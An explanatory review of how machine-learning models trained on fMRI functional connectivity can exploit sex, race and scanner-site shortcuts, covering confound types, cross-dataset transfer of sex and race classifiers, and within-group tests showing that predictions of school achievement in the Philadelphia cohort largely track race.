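# Demographic shortcuts in machine-learning models of brain connectivity: sex, race and site confounds, cross-dataset tests and bias audits

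## What is a demographic shortcut in a model trained on brain connectivity?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that follow it. Functional connectivity is the correlation over time between the fMRI signals of two brain regions, so it is high when the signals rise and fall together. Researchers train machine-learning models on functional connectivity to predict age, intelligence, school achievement, personality and psychiatric diagnoses. Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) write in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* that the eventual aim is to find new clinical biomarkers and predict how individual patients will fare in treatment.

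Connectivity also carries information about a person's sex, race, living conditions and scanner. If the target (whatever the model should predict) differs between two groups, a model can take a demographic shortcut, scoring well by detecting which group a person belongs to rather than any brain activity related to the target. The same problem occurs outside brain imaging. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs among the images in which sex, age or race can act as an unintended predictor of a clinical label.

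### From a scan to a matrix

A scanner records the brain every second or so as a grid of small cubes, called voxels, and each voxel yields a signal over time. There are too many voxels to correlate every pair usefully, so researchers first group them into regions using an atlas. *Parent–child couples display shared neural fingerprints while listening to stories* describes one widely used atlas, which has 264 regions, each a sphere 10 mm across. *Disrupted Brain Connectivity Networks in Aphasia Revealed by Resting-State fMRI* describes the usual method, which is to average the signal over the voxels in each region, compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of regions, and arrange the results in a 264 × 264 matrix for each person.

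The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal holds only each region's correlation with itself, so it has 264 × 263 / 2 = 34,716 distinct connections. *ImageNomer* (Orlichenko, Daly and colleagues, 2023) used matrices of this size for 830 young people, which gave it about 42 times as many connections as people. Li and colleagues used 400 cortical and 19 deeper regions, which makes 87,571 pairs, and one of their two datasets had 948 people.

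With far more features than people, a linear model can nearly always reproduce the scores in its training data exactly, even if those scores are random numbers, so a good fit to the training data is not evidence that the model has found a real relationship.

### Training and scoring a model

Ridge regression, one of the standard methods, predicts person i's score as a weighted sum of that person's connections, ŷᵢ = b + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ. It chooses the weights that minimise

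Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where the second term penalises large weights and λ sets how heavily. The penalty makes the problem solvable. It also favours many small weights over a few large ones, and this matters for shortcuts, because a group difference can be faint at every single connection and still be easy to read from thousands of them together. (Li and colleagues mainly used kernel ridge regression, a relative that works from the similarity between each pair of people's matrices.) For yes-or-no targets such as a diagnosis, logistic regression passes the same kind of weighted sum, s, through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns it into a probability.

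To evaluate the weights, researchers test the model on people it has not seen. In cross-validation, they split the sample into parts called folds, often ten, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. Everything learned from data, including λ, must come from the training folds. Orlichenko and colleagues used a simpler variant, training on 80% of the sample and testing on the other 20%, and repeated this 20 times.

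The score should be compared with that of a null model, which ignores the brain data and predicts the mean, or the most common class, for everybody. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a prediction error in the units of the target. When Orlichenko and colleagues predicted age, the null model's RMSE was 38.4 months and the best connectivity model's was 26. Variance explained, R², is one minus the ratio of the model's squared RMSE to the null model's, which in this case is 1 − 26²/38.4², or about 0.54. A model with an R² of zero is no better than the null model, and R² can well be negative on new people. Many papers instead report the correlation between predicted and true scores, a more lenient measure because it can be 1 even when every prediction is ten points too high.

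In classification, accuracy can be misleading when one class is larger than the other. One sample that Orlichenko and colleagues used contained 778 White and 387 Black participants, so a null model that always predicts "White" is right 67% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class, so the same null model scores 50%.

### The two conditions

A shortcut is available if and only if the features reveal the group and the target differs between the groups in the training data. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* criticises the habit of calling any variable that affects the images a confound, even if it is unrelated to the target. A scanner that brightens every image can't produce a false prediction of a diagnosis unless patients and controls were scanned on different scanners. In this broad statistical sense, a confound is a variable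 related to both the brain data and the target that can produce a predictive link between them, whatever the direction of causation.

A model can appear to predict test scores when it has only detected group membership, as an invented example shows. Take two groups of equal size, with mean scores of 95 and 105 and a standard deviation of 14 within each. Suppose that connectivity is unrelated to the score within either group but identifies each person's group perfectly. A model that outputs 95 for one group and 105 for the other has an RMSE of 14, against √(14² + 5²) ≈ 14.9 for a null model that predicts the overall mean of 100 for everyone. Its R² is 25/221, about 0.11, and its predictions correlate with the true scores at 0.34. That would look respectable, since Li and colleagues treated a behavioural measure as predictable if the correlation was above 0.15 and statistically significant.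 If the model identified the group correctly only 80% of the time, R² would drop to about 0.04, which would still easily be significant in a large sample.

Cross-validation does not expose the shortcut, because the people in the test fold come from the same pool as those in the training folds. The ten-point difference between the groups holds among them too, so the shortcut works just as well on them. Cross-validation estimates accuracy on more people from that pool, and the shortcut is useful information for that purpose. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, make the same criticism of chest X-ray research, where random splitting gives the test data the biases of the training data.

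Breaking the association in the test data exposes the shortcut. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from structural brain scans, which show anatomy, not connectivity. They built training sets in which one sex was over-represented among the patients and the other among the healthy controls, then reversed the imbalance in the test set. Performance fell markedly compared with networks whose training and test sets had matching proportions. It fell less when they did the same with race, but they had few Black participants and could not make the imbalance as severe. A within-group test also removes the shortcut by training or scoring the model within a single group. In the invented example above, R² within either group is zero.

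### Encoding, use, unequal errors and different mappings

Four claims about a model and a demographic group often travel together in this literature, and each needs its own evidence.

A model's features *encode* a group if a separate classifier can predict the group from them better than chance. For example, a neural network trained to predict reaction time encodes sex if a second classifier can use its internal features to identify a person's sex 80% of the time. Ridge regression has no internal features beyond the connections themselves, so whether it encodes a group depends on the connectivity matrices and not on the target it is trained to predict. Encoding also depends on which people are tested. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, stress that the same model can encode a group in one dataset and not in another.

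A model that encodes demographic information may not use it to make predictions. If a model predicts vocabulary scores six points lower for one group when the Black and White participants being compared have identical actual scores, features related to race are affecting its predictions. Glocker and colleagues show how encoding can occur without use through the example of a classifier that sorts coloured shapes by colour. Its features may also separate the shapes perfectly, even though the final step, which weights the features to name a colour, ignores shape. They compare the search for encoded information to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, because a negative result rules out use but a positive result does not confirm it.

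A model's errors can differ between groups even if it uses no shortcut. Suppose the boys in a study move more in the scanner than the girls, which makes the boys' matrices noisier, and a memory model is typically off by 12 points for boys and 9 for girls. This is a performance gap, but the model may not have used sex in its predictions. A model can also use a shortcut without having a performance gap. The invented model that outputs 95 or 105 relies only on the shortcut, and its RMSE is 14 in both groups.

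Finally, the groups may have *different brain-behaviour mappings*. A stronger link between two regions might go with better memory in one group and worse memory in another. No single set of weights would then suit both groups, and the model would tend to fit better for the group that supplies most of the training data. Such a difference need not be innate. Li and colleagues list socioeconomic, cultural and educational variables, as well as biological ones, as possible reasons why a common pattern is hard to find. They also tested for different mappings by comparing the patterns their models had learned with the patterns within each group.

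### Why a group variable is not always a nuisance

The obvious remedy is to strip out everything related to sex or race, for instance by confound regression, which subtracts from the data whatever a linear model can predict from the confounds. Whether that is right depends on how the group, the brain and the target came to be related. Three small diagrams, in which an arrow means "influences", cover the main possibilities:

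- Common cause: connectivity ← group → target
- Mediator: group → connectivity → target
- Selection: group → being in the sample ← target

The textbook confound is a common cause of both the model's input and its target. Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Correct deconfounding enables causal machine learning for precision medicine and beyond*, predicted hand-grip strength from grey matter volume (again anatomy, not connectivity) in UK Biobank, a large health dataset. The model reached an R² of 0.40, which fell to 0.03 once they regressed out sex, so most of its apparent success came from telling men from women. Total grey matter correlated with grip strength at 0.44 in the whole sample, but only 0.22 among men and 0.15 among women.

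In the mediator diagram, the group affects the target through connectivity. Suppose, for illustration, that a difference in connectivity between the sexes makes one sex more sensitive to pain. The features that reveal sex would then be part of the mechanism the model is supposed to find, and regressing out sex would discard it. Accuracy would fall here too, and people could easily mistake the drop for proof of a shortcut.

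Correlations can't show which diagram applies, because a common cause, a mediator and a common effect can all produce the same table of correlations. Komeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, so it is a little odd that they also take the collapse in their grip-strength model as a sign that sex is a common cause. They offer better support for that conclusion from outside the data. Sex hormones affect muscle mass as well as grey matter, so sex can influence grip strength without acting through the brain.

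Selection is easier to overlook because the association does not exist outside the study. If a team recruits its patients at a veterans' hospital and its controls from a nursing course, most of the patients will be men and most of the controls women, even when the illness is equally common in both sexes. Adjusting for sex is sensible here, provided that the sample has some female patients and some male controls. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025) call this requirement positivity in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience*. If it fails completely, there are no patients and controls of the same sex to compare. Adjusting for sex also doesn't correct every kind of selection. If the team discards people who move too much in the scanner, and movement is related to both connectivity and illness, the resulting distortion remains after the adjustment.

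Parikh and colleagues give a more general argument against removing every trace of the group from a model. They consider a yes-or-no target that is more common in one group than in the other. If a model must give positive answers at the same rate in both groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. For an illness that affects 30% of one group and 10% of the other, the two error rates must total at least 20 percentage points, however good the data. In a Dutch tabular dataset, forcing the model's features to have the same distribution in both groups raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. A weaker constraint, which aligned the groups only among people with the same outcome, lowered the gap to 0.03 and barely reduced accuracy. The experiments covered tabular data and chest X-rays, so the figures are weak evidence about connectivity,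 though the bound applies to any data. Parikh and colleagues don't conclude that encoded group information is harmless, and all their ordinary models encoded more of it than accurate prediction required.

### The labels and the datasets

A person's group, treated as known above, is in practice an answer on a form. Race in these datasets is a social category, usually self-reported. It does not measure genetic ancestry, income or exposure to discrimination, though it may correlate with each of them. Sex is usually recorded as one of two values, which does not measure hormones.

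Studies also word their race labels differently. Orlichenko and colleagues use "European Ancestry" and "African Ancestry" for the Philadelphia data and "Caucasians" and "African Americans" for the psychosis data, and treat both pairs as races. Li and colleagues write "white Americans" and "African Americans", following the categories of the US National Institutes of Health, and note that the ABCD study defines its categories slightly differently. They describe the labels as self-reported, but Bridgeford and colleagues specify that a parent identified both sex and racial or ethnic background for the children in ABCD.

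Five datasets supply most of the evidence on shortcuts in connectivity models:

- The Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort (PNC) has fMRI scans of 1,445 healthy young people aged 8 to 23, taken at rest and during memory and emotion tasks.
- The Bipolar and Schizophrenia Network for Intermediate Phenotypes (BSNIP) covers 933 patients, 1,059 of their relatives and 459 healthy controls, with scans from six sites.
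- The Human Connectome Project (HCP) scanned young American adults at a single site; the 948 whom Li and colleagues studied were 22 to 37 years old.
- The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study (ABCD) follows more than 11,000 US children, first scanned at 9 to 11, across 21 sites.
- The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) pools scans of autistic people and controls that many separate sites had collected.

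## Can sex and race be read from functional connectivity, and does it work in a second dataset?

Classifiers can identify sex and race from connectivity well above chance, though far from perfectly. In the PNC, Orlichenko and colleagues trained logistic regression on all 34,716 connections and correctly identified race for 85% of the people tested and sex for 78%. The null model would have scored 55% for race and 51% for sex. The race model classified people only as Black or White, and the sample included 326 Black and 407 White participants.

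They then repeated the analysis with just ten of the nearly 35,000 connections, which they chose using only the training data. Accuracy was 72% for race and 62% for sex. The ten connections therefore gave more than half of the full race model's improvement over the null model and about two-fifths of the full sex model's.

Much of the remaining signal is spread thinly across the brain. In *Sex Classification by Resting State Brain Connectivity*, Weis, Patil and colleagues (2019) divided the brain into 436 regions and trained a separate sex classifier on each region's connections with the other 435. They used 434 HCP participants, half of them men. Accuracy averaged 68.7% across regions and reached 75.1% in the best one, and all but five regions beat chance. Removing a few highly predictive connections would therefore not prevent a model from predicting a person's sex.

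### Recent classifiers

Metoki, Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy*, compared connectivity with anatomy in 3,129 ABCD children who had kept still for at least eight minutes of scanning. They used a support vector machine, which separates two groups with the widest possible margin. It identified sex with 85% accuracy from connectivity, 76% from cortical thickness and 70% from cortical volume. Adding either anatomical measure to connectivity left the accuracy at 85%. The comparison somewhat favours connectivity, which supplied 77,421 features against 333 for each anatomical measure. They also divided every volume by the child's intracranial volume (the space inside the skull), which removes the most obvious anatomical difference between the sexes.

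They trained these models only on children who gave the highest possible answers to a questionnaire on how closely their felt and expressed gender matched their sex assigned at birth. Boys made up 57% of this group. Among the other children, 65% of whom were girls, the connectivity model's accuracy was 78%. Balanced accuracy was 85% in the first group and 79% among the other children. The drop suggests that the connectivity pattern is somewhat related to gender as well as sex, but the team could not predict the questionnaire scores from connectivity.

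In *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth*, Keller, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the layout of 17 functional networks across each child's cortex, rather than connection strengths, in 6,437 ABCD children. They split the children into two matched samples, and their models classified sex with 87.4% accuracy in one and 87.2% in the other, compared with 82.9% in their earlier study of 693 people from the PNC. This is a solid replication, but they trained new models in each sample, so it doesn't show how well a trained model would work in a different dataset.

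*Sex Classification Based on the Functional Connectivity Patterns of the Language Network* (Lajoie, DeRoy and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of the recent accuracies, 91.3% for HCP participants, using the connections of eight regions chosen for their role in language. Accuracy was 78.1% on 112 people kept entirely apart, and this is the figure to compare with other work. The gap probably comes from the resampling. The researchers drew people at random with replacement from a training pool of 446, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and then cross-validated on the result. Someone drawn twice could be in both the training folds and the test fold, so the model could classify them by matching them to their own training data. With 20 folds, about 61% of the test entries would have a copy in the training data. A model that got all of those right, and 78% of the rest, would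 score about 91%.

Models can also work directly from the fMRI signals, without a correlation matrix. Khodabandehloo and Rajimehr (2025), in *Deep Learning Inductive Biases for fMRI Time Series Classification*, compared several kinds of neural network on about 180 HCP participants. Convolutional networks, which look for short patterns that recur over time, detected sex best. Their performance dropped substantially when the researchers averaged the signals of all the regions in a functional network into one. Much of the information therefore lay in the relations between regions, which a connectivity matrix also records.

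For race, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, ran a more controlled test than the one in the PNC. They matched self-described African American and white American participants on age, sex and head motion, which makes chance 50%, and adjusted for intracranial volume, education and income. Accuracy was 77.9% in the HCP, which had 101 African American participants, and 62.5% in HCP-Development, a companion dataset of people aged 6 to 21, which had 68 African American participants.

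These figures come from a standard atlas. When the team fitted the region boundaries to each person's brain, accuracy rose to 85.3% and 81.7%. It should have fallen if the classifier had worked only because the standard atlas fits one group worse, so poor fit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What could carry the signal?

A classifier's accuracy does not show what it is detecting. A sex classifier, for example, may be detecting brain size, since men's brains are larger on average. Software has to shrink larger brains more to fit the standard template, which could change how signals mix within a region.

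Weis and colleagues tested this by assembling 130 men and 130 women from the HCP with matching grey matter volumes. Average accuracy across regions was 64.7%, compared with 68.7% before matching, so most of the signal remained. They attribute the drop to the smaller sample, which is plausible, but they did not train on 260 unmatched people to check whether the matching itself contributed. Classification was also no more accurate in the regions where men and women differed most in grey matter volume (the correlation was 0.04).

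Results from anatomical scans are similar. Wiersch's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Multivariate Statistical Approaches to investigate Sex Differences in Brain and Cognition*, summarises work in which models trained on men and women of matching brain size still classified sex accurately. Brain size may well contribute to the connectivity signal, but it can't explain all of it. The same is true for race, because Han and colleagues adjusted for intracranial volume.

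Head motion creates false correlations between regions, so a model could tell two groups apart only because one moves more. Among the HCP participants whom Weis and colleagues used for training, men and women moved about equally. In ABCD, boys moved slightly more than girls even after Metoki and colleagues discarded the worst images, with an average displacement between successive images of 0.13 mm versus 0.12 mm. Both ABCD teams regressed average motion out of their features and still classified sex with at least 85% accuracy. Motion therefore explains little of the sex signal, unless it has effects that a linear adjustment for average motion misses.

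Physiology is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because anything that alters blood flow or breathing can change the correlations between brain regions without any difference in neural activity. Metoki and colleagues cite evidence that blood flow in the brain differs between the sexes, and that sex differences in connectivity vary over the menstrual cycle. Keller and colleagues found no significant association between children's network layouts and their pubertal stage or hormone levels, which counts against puberty as the source of the sex differences at ages 9 and 10. None of the classifiers described so far adjusted for heart rate or breathing rate, although the standard cleaning of fMRI data removes some of their effects.

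Metoki and colleagues' results suggest that the brain networks a classifier relies on are weak evidence about the cause, because a routine choice in data cleaning can greatly change which ones matter most. Like many teams, they subtract the average signal of the whole brain, which contains traces of motion and breathing. Without this step, accuracy hardly changed, at 83.4%, but the most important networks were mainly those involved in movement, instead of the visual networks and the default mode network (regions that are most active when a person has no task).

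Living conditions could also affect connectivity, and in the United States they differ on average between Black and White people. Han and colleagues trained further models to predict education, income, substance use, sleep and physical activity from HCP connectivity. Accuracy was low, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.19, but the connections that predicted income were largely the same ones that predicted race, with weights correlated at −0.70 (the sign only reflects how the groups were coded). For education, the correlation was −0.61. In a separate analysis, education and substance use statistically accounted for part of the association between race and connectivity.

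That analysis used data from one point in time and one summary of connectivity that captures about 23% of its variance, so it can't establish that schooling changed anyone's brain. Race also remained detectable after the adjustment for education and income, but those two variables leave out much of people's living conditions, including wealth, neighbourhood and exposure to discrimination.

Han and colleagues also compared their map of race-related connectivity with maps of gene activity. Of 1,701 genes whose activity in the brain differs with genetic ancestry, 465 matched the connectivity map. They think this limited overlap points more towards environment and lifestyle than towards ancestry. This evidence is weak either way because the gene maps came from six donors.

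The remaining possible explanation is the scanner, because its settings can indicate a person's group if sites with different scanners recruited different mixes of people. Scanner settings can't explain the results from the main HCP study, which scanned everyone at one site, but they could matter in pooled data. A second dataset with other scanners offers a more direct check.

### Sex classifiers in a new dataset

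Cross-dataset transfer means training a model on one dataset and testing it, unchanged, on another. Weis and colleagues tested their HCP classifiers on 1000BRAINS, a population study whose participants were 63 years old on average and were scanned with different settings. Average accuracy across brain regions fell from 68.7% to 60.0%. They also trained one model on the whole connectivity matrix. It scored 74.8% in cross-validation and 70.4% on 310 further HCP participants, but 51.1% in 1000BRAINS, where always answering "male" would have scored 54%.

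The small drop within the HCP shows that the model had not simply memorised its training participants. Much of what it had learned was specific to the HCP's participant ages, scanner and data processing. A whole-brain model with 94,830 connections to choose from has far more ways to pick up such details than one with 435. The model may also have still tended to give men higher scores than women but placed too many people on the wrong side of its decision threshold, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

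Wiersch, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *Sex classification from functional brain connectivity*, asked what kind of training sample makes a classifier travel better. They used the same region-by-region method on four datasets:

- HCP, with 878 people aged 28 on average
- GSP, with 854 people aged 23 on average
- eNKI, with 190 people aged 20 to 83
- 1000BRAINS, with 1,000 people aged 61 on average

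They also built two compound samples that mixed all four datasets, one of 854 people and one of 2,190. They used a fifth dataset, AOMIC, with 370 people in their early twenties, only for testing. The figures that follow are balanced accuracies, averaged over the best-performing tenth of the regions.

The HCP classifiers did best in cross-validation, scoring 73.5%, but worst on the other datasets, scoring between 58.4% and 59.8%. Classifiers trained on each of the other three datasets scored 66% or 67% in cross-validation and between 58.4% and 65.8% on datasets they were not trained on. Outside their own datasets, GSP classifiers did best on eNKI, and eNKI classifiers did best on GSP. Age does not explain why the HCP classifiers did so poorly on other datasets, since GSP participants are also young and GSP classifiers did better. Wiersch and colleagues suspect the causes are overfitting and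 the different software used to process the HCP data.

Training on a mix of datasets improved performance. Models trained on the large compound sample scored 67.9% in cross-validation and between 65.5% and 74.6% on the test samples. Sample size explains only part of the improvement, because models trained on the small compound sample also beat those trained on most of the single datasets, including larger ones.

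These results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. The compound classifiers were trained on other people from four of the five test datasets, so only AOMIC tested them on a new dataset. And the 74.6% comes from just 48 eNKI participants. With so few people, some regions will score well by chance, and averaging only the best tenth of the 436 regions favors those regions. When Wiersch and colleagues averaged over all the regions, eNKI no longer had the highest average.

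AOMIC gives the fairest comparison. Classifiers trained on HCP scored 58.4% there, those trained on the small compound sample scored 62.4%, and those trained on the large compound sample scored 65.5%, only 2.4 points below their cross-validation result. Classifiers trained on GSP beat those trained on the small compound sample on AOMIC, so mixing datasets does not guarantee better transfer. Better transfer seems possible, since Khodabandehloo and Rajimehr cite an earlier neural network that kept an accuracy of around 90% across independent studies.

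### Race classifiers between Philadelphia and BSNIP

Orlichenko and colleagues ran the equivalent test for race in both directions between the PNC and BSNIP datasets. The test was demanding because the PNC consists of healthy young people, while the BSNIP sample included people with psychosis. Models tested on the dataset they were trained on were right 85% of the time in the PNC and 79% in BSNIP. The last three columns below are calculated from the group sizes and the accuracy in each group.

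| Trained on | Tested on | Black participants identified | White participants identified | Overall accuracy | Always answering "White" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNC | BSNIP | 76% of 387 | 64% of 778 | 68% | 66.8% | 70% |
| BSNIP | PNC | 38% of 326 | 90% of 407 | 67% | 55.5% | 64% |

Race information transferred from PNC to BSNIP. The PNC model correctly identified 76% of the Black participants in BSNIP and had a balanced accuracy of 70%, against 50% for a null model that labels everyone White. Its overall accuracy of 68% was barely higher than the null model's because it misclassified some of the White majority.

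In the other direction, the BSNIP model missed 62% of the Black participants in the PNC, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. A shifted decision threshold could produce these numbers, so they don't establish that the model could not recognise Black participants outside BSNIP.

Logistic regression gives each person a score and classifies them as Black if the score is above a threshold. Suppose that in a new dataset each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for White participants and 1 for Black participants. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the means, classifies 69% of each group correctly. A threshold of 1.3 classifies 90% of White and 38% of Black participants correctly, the same as in the PNC. A threshold of 0.3 gives 62% and 76%, within two points of the BSNIP results. The two models may therefore have separated the groups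 about equally well and differed only in where their thresholds fell.

A threshold might end up in the wrong place for two reasons. Two-thirds of the BSNIP training sample was White, and logistic regression builds such proportions into its constant term, so the model tends to predict "White" in doubtful cases. Differences in scanner, age or illness may also shift everyone's connectivity in one dataset, moving all the scores by the same amount. A shift that moved PNC participants' scores towards "White" in the BSNIP model would move BSNIP participants' scores towards "Black" in the PNC model, and the errors do lean in those directions.

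The area under the ROC curve (AUC) would check this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen Black participant has a higher score than a randomly chosen White one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on the threshold. In the bell-curve example it is 0.76. If the BSNIP model's AUC in the PNC were about that high, the threshold would be the main problem. If it were nearer 0.64, the model would separate the groups poorly at any threshold. Orlichenko and colleagues do not report the AUC. Another check would be to reset the threshold using some of the PNC participants and test on the rest.

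Even on the more favorable interpretation, transfer roughly halved the separation between the two groups' average scores, from about two standard deviations to about one. A separation of about two standard deviations corresponds to being right 85% of the time in both groups, as the PNC model roughly was on PNC data.

Han and colleagues offer weaker evidence that race-related patterns recur. They averaged their classifier's weights within each region, and the resulting maps for the HCP and HCP-Development correlated at 0.73. But they did not test the model from either dataset on the other dataset, and similar maps don't guarantee accurate predictions.

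### Anatomy or image contrast?

Transfer between datasets can also help separate the effects of the scanner from differences between people. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) did this for structural scans. They used a neural network to split each scan into an image that kept the anatomy but suppressed differences in brightness and contrast, and a list of 512 numbers describing the contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. They then trained classifiers for sex and race on the original scans and on each part, in the HCP and in two datasets of older adults, OASIS and ADNI.

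Within a dataset, models predicted sex and race nearly as accurately from the anatomical images as from the original scans. Balanced accuracy with the anatomical images was 93% to 96% for sex and 81% to 90% for race. With contrast alone, it was 71% to 81% for sex. For race, it was about 70% in two datasets and 50% in ADNI, which is no better than guessing.

Between datasets, the contrast signal mostly vanished. There were six ways to train on one dataset and test on another, which makes twelve results for sex and race together, and eight of these lay between 50% and 53%. The exceptions included 70% for sex from ADNI to OASIS and 70% for race from the HCP to OASIS. The anatomical images kept much more of their accuracy, with 61% to 89% for sex and 82% to 99% for race. They sometimes travelled better than the original scans. For sex, from ADNI to the HCP, the original scans gave 62% and the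 anatomical images 81%. (The 99% for race was a test on ADNI, which has only 84 Black participants.)

So the contrast signal was largely specific to its dataset, and most of what transferred was anatomical. But anatomy and contrast were not fully separated. A classifier could still identify the scanner or protocol from the anatomical images 42.5% of the time, where chance was 6.7%, and the contrast numbers predicted intracranial volume with an R² of 0.81. Avci and colleagues attribute most of that prediction to different kinds of participants having been scanned with different settings, since the settings alone, without any image, gave an R² of 0.74.

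That can hardly explain the HCP result, where sex was identified from contrast with 81% accuracy although everyone was scanned at the same site. Some anatomical information had probably leaked into the contrast numbers there. Avci and colleagues also used a smaller network for the contrast numbers than for the images, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two results.

These results apply to connectivity only by analogy. A correlation does not change when a scanner makes one region's signal uniformly brighter or stronger, so such differences in contrast should matter less. But scanners also differ in noise and in how often they take an image, and both affect correlations.

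### Why transfer does not identify a cause

At least part of the functional connectivity signal for sex and race carries over to a second dataset, so the signal can't be entirely specific to the first. A model that predicts achievement or diagnosis could therefore rely on a demographic shortcut that works in both datasets, so its success in the second doesn't by itself rule out a shortcut.

But a classifier can transfer by detecting anything associated with group membership in both datasets. Suppose a race classifier detected only the effects of poor sleep, and Black participants in both studies lived on noisier streets and slept worse. The classifier would transfer, and a researcher might mistake this for evidence of an inherited difference in brain organisation. Similarly, a sex classifier could transfer by detecting differences in brain size or breathing. Avci and colleagues' finding that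 anatomy transfers does not settle whether the differences are inherited, because living conditions can also affect anatomy.

Poor accuracy in a second dataset is equally hard to interpret. The signal can be real in both datasets, but the model can still perform poorly because the threshold has shifted or the participants are forty years older than those in the first.

Testing race classifiers on another American dataset would therefore add little evidence about the cause. Han and colleagues note that racial inequalities differ between countries, and all their participants were from the United States. A more informative test would use data from a country where the same racial categories are associated with different schooling, incomes and neighbourhoods.

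## Which predictions turned out to depend on race or sex?

Models can predict race and sex from connectivity well enough to use them as a shortcut, but the shortcut only helps if the target also differs between the groups. School-achievement test scores clearly differ between Black and White participants in the PNC, as does grip strength between men and women in the HCP. In both cases, a model that seemed to work lost nearly all its accuracy once group membership could no longer help it, which suggests a shortcut. But the achievement analysis also halved the training data, and the grip-strength correction may have removed real biological signal, so each drop needs to be compared with the drop that a shortcut alone would cause.

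### School achievement in the Philadelphia data

The Wide Range Achievement Test (WRAT) is a standardised test of scholastic skills. Before training any models, Orlichenko and colleagues checked the PNC participants' scores, with the effect of age regressed out, for possible confounds. Male and female participants had similar scores, but White participants scored clearly higher on average than Black participants. Nearly all the connections that correlated with the score also correlated with race, and more strongly.

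A shortcut would produce this overlap, but so could a brain mechanism that affected achievement and differed between the groups. If race is the only link between a connection and the score, their correlation is the connection's correlation with race multiplied by race's correlation with the score. Race correlates with the score at about 0.4 in the PNC, so under that condition a connection that correlates with race at 0.3 would correlate with the score at about 0.12.

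The team therefore compared ridge models trained on the whole sample with models trained and tested within one group. They did the same with 10,433 single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. The figures are RMSEs in WRAT points:

| Participants | Null model | Connectivity | SNPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 15.1 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
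| Black participants only | 13.9 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| White participants only | 14.0 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

The connectivity model had an R² of 0.19 in the whole sample, but 0.01 among Black participants and −0.01 among White participants. Orlichenko and colleagues conclude that the model was really predicting race.

The genetic result is less clear-cut. SNPs can identify race perfectly, and six of the 20 SNPs most correlated with race were also among the 20 most correlated with the score. Chance alone would usually produce no overlap. The SNP models' R² fell from 0.14 in the whole sample to 0.07 among Black participants and 0.06 among White participants. The abstract overstates this drop by describing the predictive ability as disappearing. Nearly half of it remained, although the remainder was not statistically significant.

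Even a significant result within each group would not show that these variants affect achievement, because ancestry also varies among people who report the same race and can correlate with schooling or family circumstances. Orlichenko and colleagues reject the idea that race itself causes differences in achievement, and they found that scores also varied with the mother's education.

### How much could a race detector explain?

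The within-group test would be more convincing if a model that detected only race could achieve about the same accuracy on the whole sample. A later paper, *A Demographic-Conditioned Variational Autoencoder for fMRI Distribution Sampling and Removal of Confounds* (Orlichenko, Qu and colleagues, 2024), provides the numbers to check this. It used data from 1,154 PNC participants and included a baseline model given only each person's race. The 619 White participants had a mean score of 108.7 and the 535 Black participants a mean of 95.7, with standard deviations of about 14.8 in both groups.

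If a fraction p of the sample belongs to one group, the means differ by d, and the standard deviation within each group is s, group membership explains this share of the variance:

p(1 − p)d² / [p(1 − p)d² + s²]

With p = 0.54, d = 13 and s = 14.8, the share is 42/261, or 16%. The race-only model gives the same answer, since its RMSE was 13.91 against 15.18 for the null model, and 1 − 13.91²/15.18² is also 0.16. (Both RMSEs are about 6% lower than the standard deviations imply, so the models may have used a slightly different set of scores, but this doesn't affect the share.)

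In the 2023 study, classifiers identified race from connectivity with 85% accuracy. If two groups are the same size and a classifier is right with probability a in each, its guesses correlate with true race at 2a − 1, which is 0.70 here. Race correlates with the score at 0.40, so if the guesses are related to the score only through race, they correlate with it at 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, which gives an R² of about 0.08.

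The connectivity models in the 2024 paper came close to that:

| Input | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Race only | 13.91 | 0.16 |
| Connectivity at rest | 14.73 | 0.06 |
| Connectivity during an emotion task | 14.46 | 0.09 |
| Connectivity during a memory task | 14.44 | 0.095 |
| SNPs | 14.03 | 0.15 |

SNPs fit the pattern too. They reveal race perfectly, and they explained almost as much of the variance as the race label did.

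The 8% estimate rests on assumptions that could make it too low or too high. It treats the detector's output as a yes-or-no guess. A detector that outputs a probability would explain slightly more, about 9% if its underlying scores are normally distributed. The estimate also assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to achievement. If the Black participants it misclassified as White tended to have higher achievement scores, it would explain more. But a ridge model trained on achievement, which is only a noisy proxy for race, would probably detect race less accurately than a classifier trained on race labels.

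The 85% also comes from a different subset of the PNC. In the 2024 paper, classifiers trained on synthetic scans from the team's network, DemoVAE, identified race in real scans about 93% of the time. At that accuracy, a race detector would explain about 12% of the variance. But DemoVAE was trained on PNC scans, so the 93% may be too high.

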